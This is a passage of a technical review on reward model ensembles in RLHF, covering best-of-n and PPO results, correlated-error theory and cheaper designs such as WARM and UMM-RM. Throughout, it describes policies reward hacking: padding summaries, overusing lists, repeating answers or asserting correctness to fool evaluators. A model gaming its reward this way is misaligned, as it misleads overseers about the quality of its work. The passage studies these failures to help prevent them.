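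Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much language models disagree when predicting the next word or word fragment. Models that shared more of their training before splitting up disagreed less, along a regular curve. Disagreement also shrank slowly with size, falling by 24% to 37% for each tenfold increase in parameters on their fitted curves for public model families. If reward models behave like the language models they are built on, separate pretraining with different seeds should still bring some variety at sizes well beyond 3 billion parameters.

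### What the ensembles gained

The first test was best-of-n sampling, with 64 answers per prompt for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness. A win here means that the XXL judge scored the chosen answer above one from the starting policy, so 50% would be no improvement. The ensembles in this table use the mean:

| Task and size | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
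| TL;DR, base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, base | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, large | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR at XL size, the pretrain ensemble raised the win rate from 85.3% to 90.0%, cutting the share of prompts without a win by about a third. The fine-tune ensemble gained less than half as much. Model size mattered at least as much as ensembling. Five large models from separate pretraining runs, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, won 85.0% of the time on TL;DR, about the same as one XL model with 3 billion. On Helpfulness they did slightly better than the single XL model.

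PaLM 2 evaluated only the XL results and mostly confirmed them. Single reward models did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. The advantage of pretrain over fine-tune ensembles was significant on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness.

PPO put the reward models under much more pressure. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy for 20,000 steps and repeated the training with different KL coefficients. If the reward were sound, loosening the penalty should bring a higher score from the XXL judge, or at least not a lower one. The scores on TL;DR, again with the mean, were:

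| Size | KL coefficient | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Large | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Large | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Base | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Base | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| Base | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

With large reward models, loosening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score for single models and the fine-tune ensemble, while the pretrain ensemble's score kept rising. With base models, all three scores fell, but the pretrain ensemble's fell least. With XL models, none of the scores fell on TL;DR. There, the two kinds of ensemble scored about the same when they used the mean of their members' rewards, at 2.36 and 2.37, compared with 1.73 for a single model. When they used the median, the pretrain ensemble scored 2.43 and the fine-tune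 ensemble 2.21.

The XXL judge may overrate the policies because it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. The PPO policies showed more reward hacking when PaLM 2 was the judge, and their win rates fell as they moved further from the starting policy. But ensembles also did better than single models under PaLM 2, and policies trained with pretrain ensembles matched or beat those trained with fine-tune ensembles while staying closer to the starting policy.

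On XSum/NLI, by contrast, ensembles of either kind barely helped. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that writing very little is an easy way to achieve factual consistency, and that every reward model gives such short outputs high scores.

The choice of combining rule mattered less than the choice of members. Besides the mean, the median and the minimum, Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes disagreement more strictly than the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues. If four members agree and the fifth overrates an answer by e, the mean rises by e/5 but the standard deviation is 2e/5, so the combined reward falls by e/5, however small e is. The reward still falls slightly if two of the five overrate the answer by e, but it rises if three do. The median also rises only if at least three members overrate the answer.

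Cautious rules for combining the reward models' scores helped little. For pretrain ensembles of XL models on TL;DR, the best-of-n win rate was 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. The cautious rules were slightly ahead only with base models on TL;DR. Under PPO, no rule was reliably best. In one of the worst cases, Helpfulness with base models and a coefficient of 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation raised the fine-tune ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's score from 1.22 to 0.64.

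If the main problem had been the policy exploiting one or two ensemble members, the cautious rules should have clearly beaten the mean. More likely, most members shared the remaining mistakes. But the cautious rules also lower the scores of good answers, which could have hidden any benefit.

### The hacks that survived

Rewards and win rates don't show how a policy achieved them, so Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the policies' outputs. They identified five patterns that appeared during PPO and tracked each through training. They compared policies trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble of large reward models with policies trained on each member alone.

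**Lists.** In the Helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list form. By the end of training, the policy trained on the ensemble used lists in about half of its answers, as did three of the five policies each trained on a single member. Apparently not every member rewarded lists, but three of five are enough to raise the mean reward for lists, and would often be enough to raise the median.

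Oddly, the reward models favoured lists although the human choices show no such preference on average. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that very little data can create a preference for lists. They removed every example with a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored the list version of an answer higher 51% of the time, close to indifference. When they added pairs in which the list version was the preferred answer, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. An imbalance that small, perhaps confined to certain kinds of question, would hardly show in the averages. The preference could also come from pretraining, if all five runs produced it.

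Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, and it chose the list version about 76% of the time when the answers were otherwise identical. If PaLM 2 preferred lists to a similar degree, it would have counted some of the list-making on Helpfulness as improvement.

On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length. People had preferred slightly longer summaries in the comparisons, but the trained policy's summaries were far longer than was typical of the data. The longest passage that a summary shared with the original post also doubled in length. The data contained a slight preference for this overlap, which training magnified, though some of the extra copying may follow from the extra length. Each of the five ensemble members produced the same drift when used alone.

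On XSum/NLI, by contrast, summaries quickly became shorter and included fewer numbers, which reduced the chance of getting one wrong. This happened whether the policy was trained against any single member of the ensemble or the whole ensemble.

The last two habits are the hardest to judge. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) introduced this training method in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* and warned that it could make summaries less informative. In their own experiment with a larger policy, the average summary shrank from about 22 words to 18. Yet human raters found 56.6% of the new summaries fully supported by the article, up from 27.3%, and said that 78.0% covered the important points, up from 61.6%. The summaries that came with the dataset were poor examples to learn from, since raters found only 23.6% of them fully supported.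 Some of the numbers that a policy learns to drop were probably never in the article. Eisenstein and colleagues counted the numbers in the summaries without checking them, so we can't tell from their evidence whether dropping numbers reflects useful caution or loses information.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the members' agreement about these answers by pointing to a known weakness of ensembles. Members tend to disagree about close calls among familiar examples, where small differences between members can change which answer scores higher. Far from the training data, they can all be confident and wrong. If all five have learned to favour length, for example, they may all extend that preference to summaries far longer than any in their training data. Their scores then stay close together, so a penalty on disagreement has little effect. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove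 in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that adding members removes independent errors but not a bias that all of them share.

Biases of this kind have persisted beyond the small models of 2023. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) attempts to correct reward models that favour long answers, extra paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

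In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, using four evaluators from different developers did not prevent reward hacking, so more varied ensemble members may not be enough. Showing a single evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the maths problems helped much more, and accuracy declined only slightly over a long training run instead of collapsing. The tone or length of a reply has no such correct answer, so someone would have to collect new judgements.

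### Why the simulation gave better results

Coste and colleagues found that a cautious rule and a small KL penalty together prevented overoptimisation. The Google ensembles reduced it but often did not prevent it. The two sets of experiments differ in many ways, and nobody has tested the differences one at a time, so any explanation for the different results is partly guesswork.

Some differences between the two studies can't explain the gap in their results. The Google team's ensembles were more varied, which should have helped them. Their reward models were also mostly larger, with 220 million to 3 billion parameters against 7 million to 1.3 billion in the simulation. Best-of-n sampling doesn't explain the gap either, because ensembles did well with it in both studies. The Google team drew at most 64 answers, a KL divergence of no more than about 3.2 nats, while the simulation went to 8.4.

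The choice of judge is a more likely explanation. In the simulation, the gold model that supplied the labels also graded the results. Any bias toward length or lists in the gold model would pass through the labels into the reward models, and the policy would then score higher for exploiting it. At Google, the XXL judge was trained on the same data as the reward models but did not produce the labels, and PaLM 2 was not trained on any of that data. Judges that had less in common with the reward models detected more reward hacking.

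The labels also matter, because human labels contain shared tastes that every ensemble member learns and that random flips don't imitate. This difference may explain why the minimum and the variance penalty beat the mean under PPO in the simulation but not at Google. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random creates many mistakes that only one member makes, and those two rules are good at catching them.

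Finally, the Google policies trained for 20,000 PPO steps, compared with 3,000 in most of the simulated runs. Coste and colleagues measured how reward changed with KL divergence within single training runs. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through a run may not have reached the highest reward possible at that KL divergence, and instead trained a separate policy almost to convergence for each KL coefficient. Longer training gives a policy more time to find a weakness that the whole ensemble shares. However, the one simulated run that continued to 10,000 steps stayed close to its best gold score, so training time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

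## Why mistakes shared by every reward model survive averaging

The long summaries and needless lists that survived ensembling at Google came mostly from mistakes the reward models shared, which averaging can't cancel. An ensemble's value therefore depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated, and with more than a handful of members, it depends on little else. Recent measurements suggest that this correlation is high even between models from different companies.

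### The variance of an average error

Suppose J reward models score many answers to the same prompt, and each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Every model's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. An offset that is the same for every answer doesn't count as an error here.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. With J models there are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by J, and so divides its variance by J²:

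> variance of the mean error = [J·σ² + J(J − 1)·ρσ²] / J² = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

As J grows, 1/J approaches 0 and (J − 1)/J approaches 1, so the variance falls towards ρσ². It never goes below that, however many models the developer adds.

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent models that would do equally well:

> effective number of members = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1960s, because interviewing five people from one household gives less information than interviewing five strangers. Afrin and Shihab apply it to reward models. If the errors of five models have a pairwise correlation ρ of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.6σ², compared with 0.2σ² for five independent models. The five are equivalent to about 1.67 independent models. A hundred such models are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never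 raise this above 1/ρ, which is 2.

Lowering the correlation between members' errors helps more than adding members. Five members with a correlation of 0.25 are as effective as 2.5 independent ones, which is better than any number of members with a correlation of 0.5.

### How strongly real models' errors are correlated

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation for nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The test had 1,000 pairs, each labeled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

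The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine models got 72.0% of the pairs right, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

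Hard questions could produce such a correlation without any shared bias, since every judge is more likely to fail on them. Kohli checked this by sorting the pairs into three groups according to how much the human labellers disagreed, then shuffling each model's errors within each group. Shuffling keeps the effect of difficulty, at least as human disagreement measures it, and removes any other link between the models. The average correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.06, so most of it must have another cause, though three groups are a coarse measure of difficulty.

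Unanimous agreement was also weak evidence that an answer was right. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Using models from different developers barely helped. Two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, and two from different developers averaged 0.389. The two most closely correlated models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the panel fell to the equivalent of 1.93 independent judges, because the better models tended to fail on the same pairs. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

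These judges were language models following a prompt, and classifying sentence pairs is quite different from scoring a chatbot's answers. Kohli's closest test to reward modelling used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. On that test, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges, with an average correlation of 0.44. The panel chose correctly 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge did so 95.5% of the time. However, a developer needs correct labels to identify the best judge, and without them a panel may still be safer.

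The models in the panel date from 2024 and 2025, and better models won't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models on public tests and found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those.

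There is less evidence on reward models themselves, and it is mixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of the rankings. They added the words "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of some answers. Given two copies of a wrong answer, one with the hedge and one without, all five models tended to prefer the one without, so any ensemble of them would train a policy to sound certain. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

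Their length biases, however, pointed in different directions. Fein and colleagues gave the models a wrong answer and a correct answer to a maths problem, then lengthened the correct one from about 170 words to about 480. The oldest model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer ones picked it less often, probably because their developers had overcorrected when curating the training data to remove a preference for length. An ensemble that mixed old and new models would cancel part of this bias. Opposite biases lower ρ in the formula and can make it negative.

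Some shared errors come from the pretrained model on which the reward models are built. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Gemma and Llama favour different values, and that this difference stopped shrinking about a third of the way through reward model training. More preference data overcame some of the bias, but a striking gap remained in publicly available reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The method used to train those models deliberately preserves features of the underlying language model, which may be why the gap remained. If all the members of an ensemble start from Llama, they will share Llama's leanings, and their scores will not reveal this.

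### What picking the highest score does to an error

Variance describes typical answers, and optimisation doesn't pick typical answers. The winner in best-of-n sampling is more likely than the other answers to have a large error in its favour. Afrin and Shihab work out how much this matters. Call the number of answers K, and let v be the variance of the ensemble's mean error. On average, the score of the chosen answer exceeds its true quality by no more than

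> √(2v · log K)

plus any offset that applies equally to all answers to the prompt.

The chosen answer's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors, so it is enough to bound the average largest error. For any positive t, exp(t × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all K errors. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, that sum averages at most K·exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t bounds the average largest error by log K/t + t·v/2. Choosing t = √(2 log K/v) minimizes this bound, giving √(2v log K).

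Here are the values for K = 64, with an error variance of 1 for each model:

| Reward models | Variance of mean error | Effective number | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.88 |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 2.23 |
| A hundred, correlation 0.5 | 0.505 | 1.98 | 2.05 |
| Five, independent | 0.20 | 5.00 | 1.29 |

The formula also shows how much extra search an ensemble can withstand. The bound depends on v · log K, and a single model reaches 2.88 at K = 64. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 reach the same bound at K = 64^(1/0.6) = 1,024, so they withstand only 16 times as much search. Five independent models would reach it at K = 64^5, or about a billion answers, so their protection would be unlimited in practice.

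Actual overstatement should be lower than the bound. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. They also prove a second bound, twice as large, on the quality lost by picking the answer the ensemble scores highest when a better one was among the K answers. Actual losses were below 12% of that bound.

The theory fits best-of-n sampling better than PPO. It assumes that all the answers come from one known source with a measured error variance. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved throughout. Training a policy can break that condition, since errors on unfamiliar answers may be larger, more correlated or both.

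### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Suppose we add a fourth answer, D, to the three in the invented example that compared the combining rules. D is a poor answer with a feature that all five models overrate, perhaps an unjustifiably confident tone. They score it 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0.

| Answer | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Weighted score (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (good, underrated by one model) | 1.66 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 1.43 |
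| D (poor, overrated by all five) | 3.00 | 2.9 | 0.004 | 2.998 |

D beats the good answer C under every rule. The variance penalty lowers D's reward by only 0.002, and taking the minimum doesn't help because every model overrates D. Both rules even widen D's lead in relative terms, since they lower C's reward because one model misjudged it.

No rule that uses only the scores can fix this without some further assumption about how quality and errors behave. If D really were an excellent answer worth 3.0, five accurate models would give it the same five scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by taking any set of scores, adding an arbitrary amount to each answer's true quality, and subtracting the same amount from every model's error on that answer. The shared error changes but the scores don't, so any calculation that uses only the scores must give the same result in both cases.

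Disagreement can even point the wrong way. Measure it by the variance of the J scores around their mean, and leave aside any constant offsets. Its expected value is

> expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Each model's error variance, σ², is exactly the sum of the variance that appears as disagreement within the ensemble and the variance of the mean error, which a policy can exploit. For five models with independent errors, 80% of the variance appears as disagreement and 20% remains in the mean. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the shares are 40% and 60%, and at 0.9 they are 8% and 92%. An ensemble whose members rarely disagree may be very accurate, or its members may share the same errors, which would make it nearly useless as a guard.

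Shared mistakes plausibly explain why Gleave and Irving (2022) found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error in an ensemble whose members all came from one pretrained model.

Finding a shared error requires comparing the ensemble's scores with an outside measure of quality. Random noise in that measure looks like a shared error, so Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures with unrelated errors. Their method computes each model's apparent error against both measures, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors, which removes the noise. In a simulation where the true variance of the ensemble's mean error was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one very noisy measure and 0.623 with two such measures.

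The practical obstacle is finding two suitable measures. Afrin and Shihab tried two larger reward models from different model families. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that one model scored higher tended to score lower on the other. The models gave conflicting assessments of the ensemble's choices on these prompts, where nobody can simply check the answer and outside evidence would be most useful.

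### What an unlimited ensemble would converge to

The results so far concern the choice among a fixed set of answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple consider a policy that training has pushed all the way to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL penalty. That policy has a known form. With starting policy π₀, reward R and KL coefficient τ, it is

> π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/τ)

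An answer's weight grows exponentially with the error in its reward. Suppose τ = 0.1 and one member of a five-member ensemble overrates an answer by 1 point. The mean is then 0.2 too high, which multiplies the answer's weight by e², or about 7. If all five members overrate it by 1 point, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The answer's probability changes by less than this because probabilities must still sum to 1. Weakening the KL penalty increases both factors and the gap between them.

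In their theorem on ensembles, a developer draws J reward models at random from a large population, such as all the models a training recipe could produce with different seeds. As J grows, the true reward of the policy aligned with the mean of the J models approaches that of a policy aligned with r̄, the average of the whole population. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√J, so halving it takes four times as many models.

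If the population is right on average, its mean reward r̄ is the true reward, and a large enough ensemble leads to the ideal policy. But if every model in the population tends to overrate length, r̄ does too, and the ensemble converges just as surely to a policy whose responses are too long.

In their proof, Monteiro Paes and colleagues first show that two policies aligned with similar rewards earn similar true rewards, differing by at most a constant times the typical gap between the two rewards on the starting policy's answers. They then use the fact that the average of J independently drawn reward models typically lies within σ/√J of the population average, where σ is the spread of the individual models.

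The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from the population, all rewards stay within fixed limits, the ensemble uses the plain mean, and the policy reaches the exact optimum. PPO did not come close to that optimum in the paper's experiments. On a safety task, the largest reward gain possible within the range of KL divergences examined was 2.76. Best-of-n reached 2.72, and the best PPO run reached 2.08. The paper tested no ensembles, on the grounds that earlier work had already established the effect.

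The 1/√J rate is also of little use for an ensemble of realistic size, because the constant in front of it can be as large as exp(2B/τ)/τ, where B is the largest reward in absolute value. For B = 1, that is about 7 when τ = 1 but nearly 5 billion when τ = 0.1. Real ensembles surely do better than this worst case. The theorem is valuable because it identifies the limit, but it offers no useful guarantee for five reward models and a weak KL penalty.

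As members are added, an ensemble's average approaches the average of all the reward models they could have been drawn from. In a fine-tune ensemble, those models all come from one pretraining run, so the average keeps that run's peculiarities. In a pretrain ensemble, they come from different pretraining runs, so those peculiarities average out and only the effects of the common data and design remain. This would explain why policies trained against Google's pretrain ensembles did better than those trained against its fine-tune ensembles but still learned to write lists.

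Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give an example of how training data can allow a large bias. Suppose people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. The loss depends on differences within a pair, so the data don't determine how a good refusal should score against a good answer. A reward model could score every refusal ten points too high and still fit its training data perfectly. Every member of an ensemble could make this mistake. If the size of the bias depends on the random seed, the members will disagree and the cautious rules may help, but they will probably agree if the bias comes from the pretrained model they share.

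### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab looked for these effects in small, publicly available reward models. In one test, they built a panel of four models from three families and measured the members' errors against a separate, larger reward model. The panel was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. That estimate may be too low, because noise in the larger model would show up as error shared by all four.

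The panel still reduced overstatement compared with a single reward model. When it chose the best of 32 answers, its score exceeded the larger model's by 0.80 on average, compared with 1.19 for the single model. The quality of the chosen answers improved less. The loss relative to the best available answer, measured by the larger model, fell from 1.80 to 1.62. With answers from a different language model, overstatement fell from 1.27 to 0.69 and the loss from 1.72 to 1.45. However, the comparison included only one panel of four and one single model, so the improvement could be due to which models were in the panel rather than how many.

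A second test removed that ambiguity by trying all 31 panels that five reward models can form, counting single models. Each panel chose among the same answers to maths problems from GSM8K. The answers are either right or wrong, so the test needed no outside reward model. The final comparison covered 120 problems with 32 answers to each.

Using all five models led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using one (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Overstatement in the scores fell by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139) on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1. Ensembling again reduced overstatement more than it improved the choices.

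The choice of combining rule made almost no difference. The mean of all five models picked a correct answer on 12 of the 120 problems. The minimum, a penalty on disagreement, and a set of weights designed to reduce correlated error each picked one on 13. The single model that had performed best on separate data picked one on 9. A correct answer was available on 44 of the problems, so every method missed most of them.

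These numbers are too small to rank the rules. The language model that wrote the answers had only 360 million parameters and solved about 3% of the problems per attempt, and one lucky pick shifts a result by almost a percentage point. The results are consistent with the theory in that caution about disagreement helped little when the members shared much of their error, but they are also consistent with a modest benefit that 120 problems are too few to detect.

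Neither test trained a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* did, using four language models as evaluators. Each evaluator read the problem and the solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the average log probability they gave to "Yes". Accuracy on GSM8K eventually fell while the reward kept rising. This is stronger evidence than the same result with a plain average of the probabilities, because a single evaluator that gave "Yes" a very low probability would have lowered the reward sharply.

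Averaging logarithms penalizes a single low score more than averaging probabilities does. If three evaluators put the chance of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the ordinary average is about 75%, but the average logarithm corresponds to only 31%. One very low score therefore removes most of a solution's reward, much as it would under a cautious combining rule. For the reward to keep climbing as accuracy fell, wrong solutions had to score well with nearly all the evaluators at once.

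In the runs with a single evaluator, the policy's reasoning became formulaic and had little to do with the problem. The policy repeated the final answer many times, or declared that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct. The researchers compare the weakness it exploited to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with statements they are given. With four evaluators, the policy arrived at similar templates and most of the evaluators accepted them, so models from four developers apparently shared this weakness.

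The test was severe in some respects. The training loss had no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, and the run continued long after accuracy had levelled off. Stopping early would have kept most of the gains, since with a single evaluator the 4-billion-parameter policy had quickly gone from about 30% accuracy to over 90%. One of the four evaluators, SmolLM3, had also proved exploitable when used alone. Stronger evaluators might have taken longer to exploit, but if their errors are as correlated as those in Kohli's panel, using four of them instead of one would add little protection.

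## Cheaper ensembles and their rivals

Correlated errors limit the benefit of an ensemble, while each added member requires more compute and storage. A developer who uses k separate reward models must train and store k language models and run all of them on every answer the policy generates. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) measured the time this takes with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. One model took about an hour to train and 382 milliseconds to score a batch of 32 answers. Four models took about four hours to train and 1,544 milliseconds to score a batch. Running the four in parallel would avoid the extra time but require four times the hardware.

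Memory can be the tighter limit, because PPO already keeps the policy, a frozen copy of the initial policy, a value function and a reward model loaded. At two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes, and five take 70, nearly all the memory of a large graphics processor. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) could not train a policy against three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models because PPO would have had to load all three.

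Some researchers share most of the network among the ensemble's members, or merge the members into one model after training. Others use a single reward model instead and change how the policy learns from it.

### Several heads on one model

Most of a reward model is a transformer that turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer, or head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Heads are tiny. With 2,048 features, a typical number for a model of about a billion parameters, a head has about 2,000 weights. Let M be the number of parameters in the transformer, L the number in a head and A the number in an adapter, a small add-on described below. The designs then compare as follows:

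| Ensemble of k members | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(M + L) |
| One transformer with k heads | M + kL |
| One transformer with k heads and k adapters | M + kL + kA |

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* tests the version in which only the heads are separate. The Stanford researchers trained one transformer with three heads that started from different random weights, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Averaged over three seeds, the policy trained with PPO reached about the same gold reward as with three separate models. Training the reward model also took less compute, because the shared model needed one pass through the preference data, while the researchers gave each separate model three.

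The drawback is that all the heads use the same features. Two heads with weights w₁ and w₂ differ in their scores for an answer by (w₁ − w₂)·h, where h is the answer's list of features. The heads can weight a feature differently, but if the transformer has merged "sounds confident" and "is correct" into one feature, no head can separate them. The good result may therefore reflect a weakness in the full ensemble, whose three members also started from the same fine-tuned model and so probably differed little too. The Stanford researchers suspect that using far more than three heads would add more noise than useful variety.

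### A small adapter for each member

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each ensemble member change the features to some extent. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added as a correction, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, B and A together have about 66,000, or 0.4% as many.

Zhang and colleagues compared three-member ensembles of each design on Llama-7B. Adapters alone worked badly because the frozen transformer had never learned to predict rewards. So the researchers first trained the whole transformer with three heads on simulated preferences, then froze it and trained an adapter and a head for each member on human preferences. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies' answers against those of a GPT-3 model.

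All the ensembles had higher win rates than a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 200 answers, the LoRA ensemble and the three separate models did best. Under PPO, where the separate models did not fit, the LoRA ensemble beat the shared heads. On MT-Bench, which uses two-turn questions, the policies scored 4.35 (±0.12) with the LoRA ensemble and 4.20 (±0.10) with the shared heads, a gap no larger than the uncertainty. The same table lists 4.16 for an ensemble of separate models, which is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues could not run one under PPO.

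The LoRA members also had a final training stage on human preferences alone, which the version with shared heads lacked, so some of LoRA's advantage could come from the order of the data. Still, the experiment gives no reason to train separate models. It also agrees with the Google experiments on the combining rule, since subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean did about as well as using the mean alone.

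### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

An adapter ensemble still has to produce several scores for every answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, go further and end up with a single reward model. The team at Google DeepMind fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained network, with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and then averages them weight by weight:

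> θ̄ = (1/k) · Σ θᵢ, and the reward is r(x, y; θ̄)

Here θᵢ is the full list of weights of model i. Scoring takes the same compute as with one ordinary reward model, though the developer still trains k models.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts usually produces a useless model, because the networks can store the same knowledge in different places. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can be averaged because accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights, a property known as linear mode connectivity.

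A short calculation shows what the averaged model computes. If the members lie close together, the score changes roughly in proportion to the weights:

> r(θᵢ) ≈ r(θ̄) + g · (θᵢ − θ̄)

where g is the gradient of the score at θ̄. Now take the average over all the members. The differences θᵢ − θ̄ add up to zero, so the last term disappears, and r(θ̄) is approximately the mean of the members' scores. To a first approximation, WARM is a mean ensemble at the price of one model.

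The approximation leaves out an effect that helps weight averaging cope with wrong labels. A reward model can memorise a mislabelled comparison by relying on some accidental detail of the two answers, and different runs tend to rely on different details. Suppose a detail affects the score through the product a·b, where a is how strongly the network detects it and b is how much the head counts it. One run in five has learned the detail, with a = b = 1, and the other four have a = b = 0. Averaging the five scores gives the detail a strength of 1/5, while averaging the weights makes a and b each 1/5, so the strength is only 1/25. In general, if a fraction p of the runs learned a detail, its strength is multiplied by p in a mean ensemble and by p² under weight averaging.

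Ramé and colleagues derive this squaring for a simplified linear network. When they swapped a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged the scores. In their main test, on summarisation, a policy trained against WARM beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, if every run has learned to favour long answers, p is 1 and WARM leaves that preference at full strength. WARM also needs all runs to start from the same pretrained network, which rules out the separate pretraining that made Google's best ensembles more varied.

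WARM also loses the warning that disagreement between members provides. For answer B in the earlier example, WARM would return something near the mean of 1.4, with no sign that one member's score was far from the others. It is uncertain how much this matters, because the cautious rules helped in the 2023 simulation but not reliably at Google. A developer could still keep the original members and occasionally run them on a sample of the policy's answers to see whether they have begun to diverge.

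### Merging experts into one reward model

UMM-RM, which Fu and Xue first posted in December 2025, also reduces the compute needed for training. It builds the variety of an ensemble into a single mixture-of-experts network, where some layers contain several alternative blocks (the experts) and a router picks a few of them for each word.

Fu and Xue make eight copies of each such block from a model that already follows instructions. One copy is always active and supplies 75% of the layer's output. The router divides the other 25% among two, four or six of the remaining seven copies. After training on preferences, the eight experts collapse into one by a weighted average:

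> merged block = 0.75 · shared expert + Σ gₑ · expert e, where the gₑ add up to 0.25

The method fits the weights gₑ on 1,000 comparisons and produces an ordinary reward model. It scores a batch in 382 milliseconds, the same as a single model. Training takes about two hours, half the time needed to train four separate models.

In PPO runs with 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, Fu and Xue compared UMM-RM with four-member ensembles and with a three-member version of WARM. A reward model with 13 billion parameters, trained on the same human preferences, served as the gold model. The versions with four and six active experts generally reached higher gold scores than all of these rivals. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the final policies' answers, and the results were closer:

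| UMM-RM version | Opponent | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experts | Ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Six experts | Ensemble, variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| Six experts | Ensemble, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Four experts | Ensemble, mean | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |
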